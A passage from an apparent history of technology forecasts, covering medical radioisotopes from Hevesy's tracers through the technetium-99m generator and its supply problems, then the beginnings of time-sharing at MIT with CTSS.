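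In 1923 Hevesy used a lead isotope with a half-life of 10.6 hours to trace lead from the roots of bean plants to their leaves. The amounts were too small to poison the plants. A year later he and two colleagues traced bismuth, then a treatment for syphilis, through rabbits. But the natural radioisotopes available to him were of heavy elements such as lead and bismuth, which the body hardly uses.

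In 1934 Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie made radioisotopes of lighter elements in Paris, and within months Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had made many more, including phosphorus-32, by bombarding elements with neutrons. Hevesy and the surgeon Ole Chievitz left a neutron source in ten litres of carbon disulphide for some weeks, which turned a little of the sulphur into about a microcurie of phosphorus-32. They fed it to rats on bits of bread and found that a phosphorus atom stayed in a rat for about two months on average, and that even the bones constantly exchanged their phosphorus. By then Hevesy and Erich Hofer had also drunk water containing deuterium, a heavy but stable isotope of hydrogen that Harold Urey had discovered, and found that a water molecule stayed in the body for about 13 days.

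Some leading biochemists doubted the method, including S. P. L. Sørensen, who considered it unreliable. At a meeting in 1937, the Nobel laureate Otto Meyerhof objected that labelled phosphate might swap places too quickly with the phosphate in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The label would then spread even where no new molecules had formed. He was right about some experiments, but the method proved more useful than his objection suggested.

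### Medical money for a physics machine

Hevesy's best supplier of isotopes was Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who had built the first cyclotron with his student Stanley Livingston. In a magnetic field $B$, a particle with charge $q$ and mass $m$ travels in a circle, completing

$$f = \frac{qB}{2\pi m}$$

turns a second. The size of the circle does not appear in the formula. As the particle gains speed it moves outwards and covers a longer path in the same time, so a radio oscillator at one fixed frequency can push it twice on every turn. The first successful machine accelerated hydrogen ions to 80,000 electronvolts within a radius of 4.5 centimetres.

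Ernest Lawrence designed the cyclotron to break up atomic nuclei. In 1931 he asked the Research Corporation, a charity funded by patent royalties, for money to build a larger one. He said the cyclotron would serve nuclear physics and might help with high-voltage X-rays, according to Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory's *A New Lab for a New Science*. The corporation gave $5,000.

Philanthropists in the 1930s gave far more to medicine than to physics, and in 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation decided to concentrate on applying physics and chemistry to biology. Lawrence changed his appeals to match. In 1935 he admitted to Niels Bohr that biological work supported the whole laboratory, since "it is much easier to get funds for medical research". The American Institute of Physics' *The Rad Lab*, which prints the letter, adds that Lawrence sincerely believed accelerators might help to defeat cancer. In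 1937 his mother, who had a cancer that surgeons could not remove, improved dramatically after treatment with a colleague's X-ray tube. Lawrence solicited about $550,000 for his laboratory between 1931 and 1940. His largest cyclotron of the decade, the 60-inch machine of 1939, was for medicine.

Lawrence's brother John, a doctor, joined him in the mid-1930s. In 1937 John Lawrence treated polycythaemia, an overproduction of red blood cells, with phosphorus-32, which collects in the bone marrow, where the cells form. Berkeley Lab counts this as the first success against the disease. Joseph Hamilton and Mayo Soley at Berkeley then used iodine-131 to study the thyroid in patients, before Saul Hertz in Boston began treating overactive thyroids in 1941 with a mixture of iodine-130 and iodine-131. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory's *Fifty Years of Progress* lists a 1942 review of treatment with radioactive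 phosphorus, strontium and iodine.

Other treatments disappointed. Ernest Lawrence promoted radioactive sodium as nearly ideal for treating cancer, according to *Birthplace of nuclear medicine (John Lawrence)*. It never became a cancer treatment, but Hamilton used it to show how quickly the body absorbs salt, by having volunteers swallow some and timing its arrival in their hands. Robert Stone treated more than 200 cancer patients with neutron beams and concluded after the war that the late injuries outweighed the few good results. Neutron therapy later returned in a modified form, and Blosser (1993) reported in *Medical Cyclotrons* that dozens of patients a day were receiving it.

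### Moonshine and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The experiments of the time supported him. Only about one in 100,000 alpha particles from radium transforms a nucleus, and each particle starts with about five million electronvolts. Even if every transformation released 17 million electronvolts, as the splitting of lithium does, the energy released would be about a thirty-thousandth of the energy put in.

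Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in *The Times*, which irritated him. He thought of a way round the arithmetic. If a neutron could transform a nucleus that then released two neutrons, and each of those did the same, the reaction would supply its own particles. Eighty doublings give about $10^{24}$ transformations, one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

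Szilard didn't know which element would work. He favoured beryllium, which does not, and the fission of uranium was not discovered until December 1938. Rutherford was right about firing particles at a target, but he wrongly extended his conclusion to every possible method. Although Szilard was right about the principle, nobody could have established by experiment in 1934 which of the two to believe. Rutherford may have been less certain than he sounded. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject.

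Szilard also foresaw the production of radioactive isotopes, which he put ahead of power among the aims of his patent. In the summer of 1934 he and Thomas Chalmers used the radium at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London to develop a way of separating radioactive iodine from ordinary iodine.

### Oak Ridge becomes a supplier

Fermi led the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Eleven months later the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, started a larger reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It was a block of graphite with channels of uranium, built to produce plutonium and to test the process for later factories. Almost anything placed inside it absorbed neutrons, which turned nitrogen, for example, into carbon-14. The reactor could irradiate many samples at once, and in far larger amounts than a cyclotron, whose beam strikes one small target at a time.

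Manhattan Project scientists saw peaceful uses for their work before the war ended, according to Princeton University's *Beyond the bomb* (2014). In June 1946 the project announced in *Science* that it would supply about 100 isotopes. On 2 August, the day after President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, dozens of reporters gathered in front of the Oak Ridge reactor to watch the first shipment. It was one millicurie of carbon-14 for a cancer hospital in St Louis, according to Bumpus's *Taking aim at disease* (2024).

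The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over at the end of the year. Its staff described its lead in isotopes as "forced upon it more or less by accident" (quoted in Creager 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*). By 1955 the Commission had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments, according to the publisher's description of Creager's *Life Atomic*. That is an average of about 7,000 a year.

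The number of shipments is an imperfect measure of how useful isotopes were, because the Commission worked hard to raise it. The Commission wanted the public to associate atomic energy with something other than war. It sold popular isotopes below cost and trained scientists to handle them. Creager told Inside Science for *A Forgotten Legacy* that she doubted isotopes would have become so common without this promotion.

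By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled requests from abroad, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. The commissioners then voted four to one to allow exports. Lewis Strauss, a financier and admiral, dissented because he feared that other countries would put the isotopes to military use. In 1949 a senator attacked the Commission for sending a single millicurie of radioactive iron to a Norwegian defence laboratory that was studying steel. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, told Congress that isotopes were about as useful for making atomic weapons as a shovel. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, ending the American monopoly that Strauss had hoped to protect.

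### What officials promised and what doctors got

The promise of a cure for cancer attracted the most attention. Truman announced the exports at an international cancer congress, and the Commission supplied isotopes free for cancer work. In May 1947 *Collier's* magazine illustrated an article on atomic medicine with a smiling man who had risen from his wheelchair in front of a mushroom cloud. The early hope was for a "silver bullet" that never came, according to *Princeton Alumni Weekly*'s summary of *Life Atomic*.

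When the Manhattan Project announced its isotopes in 1946, *Time* reported that medicine needed them mainly to study basic biological processes, though they might also cure disease. A British review from the same period, *Applications of Recent Advances in Nuclear Physics to Cancer Research*, judged it "unlikely that inorganic radio-active isotope therapy will stand the test of time". It put more hope in attaching isotopes to organic compounds that cancer cells would absorb selectively.

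The difficulty was to deliver radiation to the tumour without irradiating the rest of the body. The thyroid takes up iodine far more strongly than any other organ, and some thyroid cancers keep this ability even after they have spread. A 1946 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* reported success against such a cancer. Most tumours do not take up any particular element as strongly. Iodine-131 therefore remained in use, while doctors gradually turned from phosphorus-32 to drugs, partly because phosphorus-32 raised the risk of leukaemia. *Phosphorus-32, a Clinically Available Drug, Inhibits Cancer Growth by Inducing DNA Double-Strand Breakage* gives a cure rate above 90% for thyroid cancers treated with iodine-131, although surgery accounts for much of that success.

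The British review was wrong about iodine, which is inorganic, like phosphate. The organic carriers hoped for in the review came into use about half a century later, when doctors began treating some lymphomas with antibodies that had isotopes attached.

Reactor isotopes helped many other cancer patients by irradiating tumours from outside the body. Reactors could turn ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of more than five years. From 1951 hospitals aimed these rays at tumours from a shielded container. This worked like treatment with X-rays or radium but was cheaper and stronger, and no one had to find a substance that cancers would absorb.

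Tracers proved more useful in biology than their promoters had promised. At Berkeley, Melvin Calvin and Andrew Benson fed algae carbon dioxide labelled with carbon-14, killed them after a few seconds and looked for the compounds that had become radioactive. By repeating this with longer exposures, they worked out the sequence of steps by which plants make sugar. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase grew some viruses with phosphorus-32 in their DNA and others with sulphur-35 in their protein. They let the viruses infect bacteria, then shook off the empty virus coats in a kitchen blender. Most of the sulphur came away with the coats and most of the phosphorus stayed in the bacteria, which was strong evidence that genes consist of DNA.

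Hevesy had mostly measured samples of tissue or urine in the laboratory, but diagnosis also needed a better way to detect isotopes inside the patient. In 1948 Robert Hofstadter found that a crystal of sodium iodide with a little thallium gives off flashes of light when gamma rays strike it, which made it much easier to detect an isotope from outside the body. A patient could drink iodine-131, and a counter held at the neck the next day showed how much the thyroid had collected. *The Medical Applications Development Program* (Stang, 1973) describes a girl whose doctors were about to cut out a lump beneath her tongue when a scan with iodine-132 showed that it was her thyroid, which had grown in the wrong place.

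Rosalyn Yalow and Solomon Berson, at a veterans' hospital in New York, found another use for tracers while studying diabetes. They injected patients with insulin labelled with iodine-131 and saw that it stayed longer in the blood of those who had taken insulin before. In 1956 they explained that these patients had developed antibodies that bound it. They then used this binding to measure insulin in blood. They mixed fixed amounts of labelled insulin and antibody and added a patient's blood. Insulin in the blood competes with the labelled insulin for places on the antibody, so the less label the antibody holds, the more insulin the blood contains. Researchers later used the same method to measure hundreds of hormones, drugs and viruses. The test exposes the patient to no radiation, and nobody seems to have predicted it in 1946.

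### Experiments without consent

Doctors also gave isotopes to people who did not know it. Between 1945 and 1947, Manhattan Project doctors and their successors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without their informed consent. They wanted to learn how fast the body excretes plutonium in order to protect plutonium workers, and the patients could expect no benefit. In Nashville, researchers gave more than 800 pregnant women drinks containing radioactive iron. At the Fernald School in Massachusetts, boys who had joined a "science club" ate breakfast cereal containing radioactive iron or calcium, and the letters to their parents did not mention radiation.

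A committee that President Clinton appointed investigated these cases and reported in 1995. It judged that the Fernald doses were small and had probably harmed nobody physically, but that the researchers had wronged the boys by deceiving them and their families. A follow-up of the Nashville study in the 1960s had found a few more childhood cancers than expected. Both studies used isotopes as tracers, the application that worked best, and the small doses made it easy for researchers to think of permission as a formality.

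Ignorance cannot explain these harms, because the people in charge had anticipated the objection. In April 1947 O. G. Haywood, an officer at the Commission, ordered that no document on human experiments be released if it might provoke a bad public reaction or lead to lawsuits. That November the Commission's general manager wrote that patients must give informed consent, but few researchers seem to have heard of the rule. In 1950 Hamilton, who had taken part in the plutonium work, warned a Commission official that a proposed radiation experiment would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch".

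### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. In September 1954 he told a dinner of science writers in New York that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", but customers still pay for nuclear electricity by the kilowatt-hour. He also expected an end to famines and much longer human lives.

What he meant is disputed. He did not mention uranium or reactors in that sentence, and his defenders, including his son, have argued that he was thinking of fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which the Commission was then working on in secret. Others reply that his listeners naturally took him to mean the reactors the Commission was promoting, and that he did little to correct them. Either way, he was talking about the next generation in a speech full of hopes, so the remark is a vaguer forecast than its reputation suggests.

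It was also not the expert consensus. In 1951 C. Guy Suits, research director at General Electric, had written that atomic power would be expensive, although his company stood to profit from selling reactors. Cheap fuel could not have made electricity free in any case, because someone would still have had to pay for the power station and the wires.

### Radioisotopes and the five-step test

A medical use counts as important here if hospitals or laboratories in several countries relied on it by 1957. Tracer research, thyroid diagnosis, radioactive iodine treatment and cobalt-60 radiotherapy qualify, but technetium, which later dominated diagnosis, does not. The result depends on which early assessment is used.

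| Start of the story | Stated purpose | Who foresaw medical isotopes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, Lawrence's large cyclotron | Nuclear physics, perhaps X-rays | Hevesy, for tracers | Use not named |
| 1942, the wartime reactors | Plutonium for bombs | Szilard; project scientists who knew the cyclotron work | Unintended by the sponsor, but anticipated |
| 1946, the isotope programme | Research and medicine | The sponsor itself | Use named; cancer cures too large, tracers ranked too low in the publicity |

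In a history that begins in 1931, the cyclotron is a physics machine that acquired a medical purpose within four years, largely because its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, needed money. Lawrence's request for funding, like Watson-Watt's memorandum, was not a forecast.

Patients had been receiving artificial radioisotopes for years by 1942, so a history that begins in that year misleadingly makes their medical use look like a surprise from the weapons programme. The same people often worked on both medicine and weapons. Paul Aebersold, who ran the distribution of isotopes from Oak Ridge, had helped the Lawrence brothers treat cancer with neutrons at Berkeley. The reactor greatly increased the supply of isotopes.

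From 1946, the medical use of radioisotopes was no surprise, though how much it would achieve and for whom still could be. The Atomic Energy Commission had good reason to prefer the story that begins with the bomb, because a weapon turned into a medicine was better publicity than a physicist finding in 1935 that medicine's patrons had more money.

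## Technetium-99m, 1957 to today

In 1957 hospitals had no use for technetium-99m, which is now the most common isotope in diagnosis. Ernest Lawrence had sent Emilio Segrè, in Palermo, a molybdenum strip that deflected the beam in his Berkeley cyclotron and had been bombarded for years. In 1937 Segrè and Carlo Perrier separated traces of a new element, technetium, from the metal. All its isotopes are radioactive. Segrè and Glenn Seaborg found technetium-99m at Berkeley a year later. The "m" stands for metastable, meaning that the nucleus holds surplus energy, typically for a few hours, and then releases it as a gamma ray.

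### A contaminant at Brookhaven

In 1954 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory on Long Island, introduced a device for supplying iodine-132, which doctors later used to locate a misplaced thyroid beneath a girl's tongue. Iodine-132 has a half-life of 2.3 hours, so most of it would decay on the way to a distant hospital. Brookhaven instead shipped tellurium-132, which decays into iodine-132 and has a half-life of 3.2 days. The tellurium stuck to powdered aluminium oxide in a small column, and the hospital washed out the iodine with dilute acid.

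The chemists Walter Tucker and Margaret Greene were refining this product when they found an impurity in it, technetium-99m. Its parent, molybdenum-99, had remained with the tellurium during purification. Molybdenum and technetium behaved on the column much as tellurium and iodine did, so the same device could supply technetium after minor changes. Tucker and Greene built the first technetium generator in 1957.

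### The patent refusal

The laboratory considered a patent in 1958 but did not get one, and accounts differ on who decided against it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Celebrating the 60th Anniversary of Technetium-99m* (2018) attributes the decision to the patent office, which was "not aware of a potential market for technetium-99m great enough" to justify "the risk of patenting". Lecture slides by Lapi, of Washington University's radiology department, word the decision differently, describing the method as "probably novel" but the product as likely to be "used mostly for experimental purposes in the laboratory". According to *Celebrating 50 Years of Nuclear Medicine Research*, written by Brookhaven's public affairs staff in 1997, the Atomic Energy Commission decided not to prepare an application because it could foresee no use for the process.

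The Commission is the more likely author. A patent office considers whether an invention is new and useful, but not normally how well it will sell. "The risk of patenting" sounds like the concern of whoever would have to pay for the application. The two wordings may also come from two letters, since Yuhas, in *Sharing the Story of Technetium-99m* (2011), mentions more than one office. All of these accounts were written decades after the decision and none reproduces a letter, so the quotations are second-hand. But they agree that the decision was made because technetium-99m looked like a laboratory material.

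The inventors might not have disagreed. Brookhaven's anniversary article reports that Tucker and Greene were themselves unsure of the device's potential.

### How the generator works

The molybdenum comes from a reactor, usually from the fission of uranium-235. Chemists dissolve the irradiated uranium, separate the molybdenum and load it onto a column of alumina as molybdate, an ion with two negative charges, which binds firmly. When a molybdenum atom decays, it becomes technetium as pertechnetate, an ion with only one negative charge, which binds weakly. Salt water poured through the column therefore carries off the technetium and leaves the molybdenum behind.

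Powell Richards, who ran isotope production at Brookhaven, described a mature version in *The Technetium-99m Generator* in about 1965. The device held five grams of alumina and measured 1.5 by 4 inches. The first 10 millilitres of salt water brought out 90 to 95% of the technetium. Earlier versions had needed dilute acid, which someone had to neutralise before a doctor could inject the product. Users called extracting the technetium "milking" and the device a "moly cow".

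Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 66 hours and technetium-99m one of 6 hours. If a freshly milked column contains molybdenum with activity $A_0$, the activity of the technetium after $t$ hours is

$$A(t) = 0.88\,A_0\,\frac{66}{66-6}\left(2^{-t/66} - 2^{-t/6}\right)$$

The factor 0.88 is there because about 12% of molybdenum decays bypass technetium-99m. At first the technetium builds up quickly, because there is little of it to decay. It peaks when it decays exactly as fast as the molybdenum replaces it, which happens at

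$$t = \frac{\ln(66/6)}{\ln 2\,\left(\tfrac{1}{6}-\tfrac{1}{66}\right)} \approx \frac{2.40}{0.105} \approx 23 \text{ hours}$$

At its peak, a column that starts with 500 millicuries of molybdenum holds about 346 millicuries of technetium. The peak is broad, so a hospital that milks its column at the same time every morning gets nearly the maximum. In an emergency it can milk the column again after six hours and get about 60% of the peak. Each morning's yield is 78% of the previous morning's. After a week the yield has fallen to 17% of its initial level, and the hospital needs a new column.

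### Why 140 kiloelectronvolts and six hours suit imaging

A gamma ray is useful for imaging if it leaves the patient's body and stops in the detector. Technetium-99m emits gamma rays with an energy of 140 kiloelectronvolts. About half of them cross 4.5 centimetres of soft tissue without scattering, and a sodium iodide crystal a centimetre thick stops most of those that reach it. The main gamma ray from iodine-131, the standard isotope of the 1950s, has an energy of 364 kiloelectronvolts and usually passes through a crystal of that thickness.

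Gamma-ray energy also affects image sharpness. No ordinary lens can focus gamma rays, so an imaging device uses a collimator, a block of lead whose holes admit only rays travelling along them. A quarter of a millimetre of lead stops half of technetium-99m's 140 kiloelectronvolt rays, but stopping half of iodine-131's takes more than two millimetres. A collimator for technetium can therefore have thinner walls and more holes.

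Technetium-99m has a half-life of six hours, which is long enough to prepare the injection and take the picture, and only a sixteenth of it remains after a day. The half-life of iodine-131 is eight days, 32 times as long. If both isotopes stayed in the body until they had decayed, a millicurie of iodine would undergo 32 times as many decays as a millicurie of technetium. Each iodine decay also emits a beta particle, an electron that damages nearby tissue and never reaches the detector, whereas technetium-99m emits none. The doctor can therefore inject far more technetium for the same dose of radiation.

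The extra activity matters because decay is random. A spot in the image with 100 counts is uncertain by about 10%, and one with 10,000 counts by about 1%. Technetium-99m decays to technetium-99, which has a half-life of about 200,000 years and so is barely radioactive. Richards calculated that a millicurie of technetium-99m leaves about three billionths of a millicurie of technetium-99.

### Richards finds a customer

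Richards had seen the value of these properties by June 1960, when he suggested technetium as a medical tracer at a meeting in Rome, in a survey of the isotopes Brookhaven made for medical research. On the way he met Paul Harper of the University of Chicago and spent the flight praising technetium to him, according to Brookhaven's web history *The Technetium-99m Generator*. Brookhaven also briefly tried the isotope in thyroid studies that year.

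In 1961 Harper ordered the first generator for the Argonne Cancer Research Hospital in Chicago. He wanted it for measuring blood flow, but he noticed that technetium collected rapidly in the thyroid and in brain tumours. The thyroid takes up pertechnetate, an ion containing technetium, because it resembles iodide. Harper and his colleague Katherine Lathrop then worked with Richards on procedures for using technetium. Brain scanning became the most useful early application. Richards acknowledged that technetium was no better than other isotopes at picking out a tumour, but larger injections made the scans faster and less grainy.

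Orders grew quickly from 1963. By 1966 companies were petitioning the Atomic Energy Commission to leave the business to them, according to Stang, who headed the Brookhaven division where Richards worked. Brookhaven agreed because it could no longer keep up with demand. Six companies took over a product that had seemed to have no market eight years earlier.

### The gamma camera

Early images came from a scanner that Benedict Cassen had invented in 1951. Its detector moved back and forth over the patient and built up the picture line by line. The process was slow and blurred anything that changed during the scan, such as blood passing through an organ.

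Hal Anger, an electrical engineer at Berkeley who had earlier worked on radar jamming, replaced the moving detector with a wide sodium iodide crystal that could view a whole organ at once. Gamma rays pass through a collimator and strike the crystal, and each ray makes a flash. Behind the crystal, an array of light-sensitive tubes records the flash, with the nearest tubes receiving the most light. If the tube at position $x_i$ gives a signal $s_i$, the camera places the flash at

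$$x = \frac{\sum x_i s_i}{\sum s_i}$$

and does the same for the other direction. The total signal gives the ray's energy, so the camera can discard rays that lost energy by scattering inside the patient and would appear in the wrong place.

Anger showed the camera at the 1958 meeting of the Society of Nuclear Medicine and received a patent in 1961, according to *The contribution of medical physics to nuclear medicine*. The camera worked best with plentiful rays of moderate energy, which technetium provided. Stang credited the generator with enabling manufacturers to offer new lines of cameras. Hospitals that had either a camera or access to technetium had more reason to buy the other.

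### The chemistry

Pertechnetate alone is of little use for most other organs. Technetium has to be attached to something the organ collects, and its chemistry is complicated. One early success was a suspension of fine sulphur particles labelled with technetium, which cells in the liver, spleen and bone marrow remove from the blood. Groups in Chicago and Baltimore prepared other compounds by first adding electrons to the technetium, which lets it combine with more substances.

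Each laboratory had its own recipe, so doctors could not easily compare results, and a hospital without a chemist could not make the compounds at all. Brookhaven responded with a kit, a small vial containing every ingredient except the technetium. A technician adds the technetium solution from the generator and shakes the vial. Stang dates the introduction of these "instant" compounds to 1971.

Americans received more than two million doses of technetium-99m that year. Five large suppliers shipped 60,979 generators in 1970 and 79,185 in 1972, when about 9% of patients admitted to American hospitals received the isotope. By 2018 more than 40 million patients worldwide were having nuclear scans each year, according to Brookhaven's anniversary article. Technetium-99m accounts for about 80% of nuclear medicine procedures, an estimate that also appears in the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99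 for Medical Imaging* (2016). About half of American use was for heart scans, mainly to show blood flow through the heart muscle.

### A few old reactors

Molybdenum-99 loses about 1% of its activity an hour, so nobody can stockpile it. Producers sell it by the activity that will remain six days after it leaves the plant. In 2006 the world needed about 12,000 curies a week by this measure, so producers had to have about 54,400 curies ready to ship. That much molybdenum-99 weighs 0.11 grams, about as much as a pinch of salt, according to the National Academies' *Medical Isotope Production Without Highly Enriched Uranium* (2009).

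Four organisations made 95 to 98% of this supply, using five reactors that had opened between 1957 and 1966. The Canadian reactor at Chalk River supplied about 40% of the molybdenum used worldwide and 60% of that used in the United States. The United States had made none commercially since 1989, when a reactor in Tuxedo, New York, closed after contaminating nearby water with tritium. The government then spent between $20 million and $50 million preparing a reactor in New Mexico to produce molybdenum, but established producers judged that it could not compete.

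In May 2009 the Chalk River reactor leaked and closed for more than a year. The main Dutch reactor, at Petten, was also out of service for part of 2010, and hospitals had to postpone scans or use other isotopes. The risk of a shortage had been visible for years, but nobody had much incentive to remove it. Governments had built the reactors for research, and molybdenum-99 was cheap because its price did not cover the cost of replacing them.

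Cheap molybdenum also discouraged alternatives. In 1971 researchers at the University of Miami showed that a cyclotron could make technetium-99m directly. According to the Chemical Institute of Canada's *Cyclotron technique for producing technetium-99m receives Health Canada approval*, hardly anyone pursued the idea until François Bénard, a radiologist in British Columbia, took it up in 2009. The method now works, but it loses the generator's great advantage, because a product with a six-hour half-life has to come from a nearby cyclotron.

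Chalk River closed permanently in 2018. In late 2024 a deformed pipe delayed a restart at Petten and caused another shortage. The Dutch and Belgian reactors, which date from 1961, were still among the main producers in 2025. The National Academies' 2009 report had listed estimated opening dates of 2014 for a French replacement and 2016 for a Dutch one, but neither was operating in 2025. For 2026 the American Medicare programme adopted a supplement of $10 a dose for technetium from domestic molybdenum, to encourage domestic production.

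### Cancer treatment returns

Radioisotopes have come back as cancer drugs, eighty years after officials first promised cures from Oak Ridge. The new drugs combine an isotope such as lutetium-177 with a molecule that binds to a protein on tumour cells. American regulators approved one for certain tumours of the gut and pancreas in 2018 and another for advanced prostate cancer in 2022. In the main trial of the prostate drug, of 831 men, median survival was 15.3 months with the drug and standard care, against 11.3 months with standard care alone. In 2025 regulators allowed doctors to give the drug earlier in the disease.

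These drugs partly change the verdict on the promises of the 1940s. Treatment with isotopes that collect in tumours did eventually arrive for cancers other than thyroid cancer, so it counts as a late effect rather than one that never came. The promises were still too large. Four more months of life with an advanced cancer is a real benefit, but the public of 1947 had been led to expect patients rising from their wheelchairs. The new drugs also depend on knowledge of proteins on the surface of cancer cells, which nobody had in the 1940s and which more isotopes from Oak Ridge would not have supplied.

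### Was the refusal reasonable?

In their 1958 refusal, officials were judging whether a patent would repay its cost, but they also predicted that technetium-99m would sell mainly to laboratories. They had no obvious reason to undervalue the isotope. Any bias at the Commission would have favored it, because the Commission liked to advertise medical uses of the atom. Use in patients is a fair measure of the isotope's importance, and 1971 is a fair year to check, because American patents then lasted 17 years and one granted around 1960 would still have been in force. By that measure the forecast was wrong, since patients were receiving about two million doses a year.

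The lack of a camera is a weak excuse for the early assessment of technetium-99m, because Anger exhibited his gamma camera in the same year and early brain scans in Chicago showed that technetium was useful with the older scanners.

The chemistry is a better excuse, because in 1958 nobody had a compound that would carry technetium to the heart muscle, and an official could not have been expected to foresee a market that depended on inventing one. But thyroid and brain scans needed only the pertechnetate that came off the column. Brookhaven had been supplying doctors with iodine-132 from almost the same device for four years, and physicists had known technetium's half-life and gamma rays since before the war. Richards needed little more than these facts to make his case in 1960.

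The forecast therefore omitted a medical use that someone at Brookhaven could have worked out at the time, which is error in Merton's sense. It was also badly wrong about the eventual size of the market, but ignorance can fairly excuse that. Brookhaven lost its royalties because of the mistake. The mistake probably did patients very little harm and may even have helped them, because six companies could enter the business in 1966 without a licence.

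## Time-sharing, 1957 to 1980

Around 1960, most people who used a large computer never touched it. They punched their programs onto cards and gave them to an operator, who copied many jobs onto a magnetic tape. The computer ran the jobs one at a time and wrote the results to a second tape for printing. This method, called batch processing, kept the processor busy, which mattered when a machine such as the IBM 7094 cost about $3.5 million. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) describes how MIT shared its computer with IBM and some 40 New England colleges in three eight-hour shifts. IBM's president raced yachts, and when a request came in to calculate handicaps, the operators had to stop the current job and run the handicap calculations first.

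Everyone else waited between 3 and 36 hours for each run, according to *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959). John McCarthy, a mathematician at MIT, wrote it to the head of the university's computer centre and explained why the delay did most harm when a program contained a mistake. To find the mistake, a programmer looked at a number in the computer's memory, used it to decide where to look next, and continued through perhaps 20 numbers. He could not know beforehand which 20 he would need, and requesting them one run at a time would take at least 60 hours. So programmers had the machine print about a thousand numbers and left most of them unread.

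### What the advocates wanted

McCarthy proposed connecting typewriters to the computer so that a programmer could try a program, inspect it, correct it and try again, with replies in about a second. While one programmer was thinking, the computer would work for another, so it would not sit idle. McCarthy guessed that programmers would get their programs working five times as fast, and that the scheme would also save some machine time. He thought this was "the way all computers will be operated in the future".

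In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*, McCarthy (1983) recalls that he soon handed the project to a colleague, Herbert Teager, because his own field was artificial intelligence. He had first tried to connect a typewriter to MIT's computer in the autumn of 1957. He also concedes that his memorandum omitted the number of terminals the scheme would need: "I'm afraid I was trying to minimize the difficulty of the project."

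Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, used the term "time sharing" in a paper of June 1959, mostly to mean running one program while another waits for a slow device such as a tape drive, so that an expensive machine does more work in a day. The computers of the SAGE air-defence system already divided their time among programs. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System*, the MIT group's programmer's guide to CTSS, described Strachey's paper as the first on time-shared computers. Strachey declined the credit in a letter of 1974. He had imagined one programmer correcting a program at a console while ordinary jobs ran, not many people who each seemed to have a computer to themselves.

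Strachey wanted time-sharing to save the machine's time, while McCarthy wanted it to save the programmer's. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, sided with McCarthy. They complained that each error in a program took hours or a whole day to remove, and wanted people to use a computer as they used a telephone exchange, at their own pace and without thinking about other users. They also expected that people would write teaching programs and that some businesses would rent a console instead of buying a computer.

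Many computer manufacturers and directors of computer centres thought time-sharing wasteful. MIT's president proposed a market survey to find out whether the university's computer users wanted it. McCarthy compared this to asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels, and left for Stanford in 1962.

### How CTSS divided the processor

Fernando Corbató, who ran MIT's computer centre from day to day, thought Teager's plans were too grand and set out to build a modest demonstration. He, Marjorie Daggett and Robert Daley showed the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) working in November 1961. It was called "compatible" because ordinary batch jobs could still run in the background.

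A program called the supervisor stayed permanently in the computer's memory. It loaded one user's program and let it run for a short burst, or quantum, until a clock interrupted. The supervisor then copied the program out to a tape (later a magnetic drum or disk) and loaded the next user's program, taking the users in turn. Engineers modified the computer so that a user's program could not write outside its own part of the memory or operate the tape drives and typewriters directly. If $n$ people all want the processor, each gets on average $1/n$ of its speed.

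Running programs in a simple circle works badly when some are long, because the computer spends much of its time copying them in and out. Corbató arranged the waiting programs in several queues instead. A program in queue $\ell$ may run for $2^\ell$ quanta. If it doesn't finish, it goes to the back of queue $\ell+1$, where its next turn is twice as long but comes only when every lower queue is empty. Short requests thus get quick answers, and a program is treated as long only after it fails to finish. Large programs start in a higher queue, so that each turn lasts at least as long as the copying. At least half the computer's time therefore goes to useful work.

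How long would one of 30 users wait? Scherr (1965), in *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, monitored about 80,000 commands on CTSS during the winter of 1964–65. On average, 35.2 seconds passed between the end of one reply and the user's next request, while the user read, thought and typed. Suppose, as a round figure, that each request occupies the computer for 1.5 seconds, including the copying. With $N$ users, a thinking time $Z$ and a service time $S$, the average response time $R$ satisfies

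$$R \ge NS - Z$$

because in the time $R + Z$ that a user takes to go once round, the computer has to serve all $N$ users. For 30 users, $R$ is at least $30 \times 1.5 - 35.2$, or about 10 seconds. With 20 users the computer has only 30 seconds of work in each cycle, so it is sometimes idle and replies usually come within a few seconds. With 50 users the wait is about 40 seconds. Tom Van Vleck, who helped to run CTSS, recalled that the staff tried 50 users and found the system unusable, and that about 30 was the limit.

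Corbató and colleagues estimated in 1962 that the computer could serve four users with a worst-case wait of 32 seconds for a trivial reply, or 120 users with faster drums. They warned that nobody yet knew how people would behave at a console. The actual number of users was 30.

Users' behaviour undermined one attempt to control the load on CTSS. When the system was overloaded, it chose a user to log out and gave that person three minutes' warning. Users spent the three minutes rushing to start whatever they still needed to finish, which increased the load and caused more people to be logged out. Maurice Wilkes, the builder of EDSAC, visited from Cambridge and showed with a few equations that any such warning would make the load swing up and down.

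### Files, mail and chat

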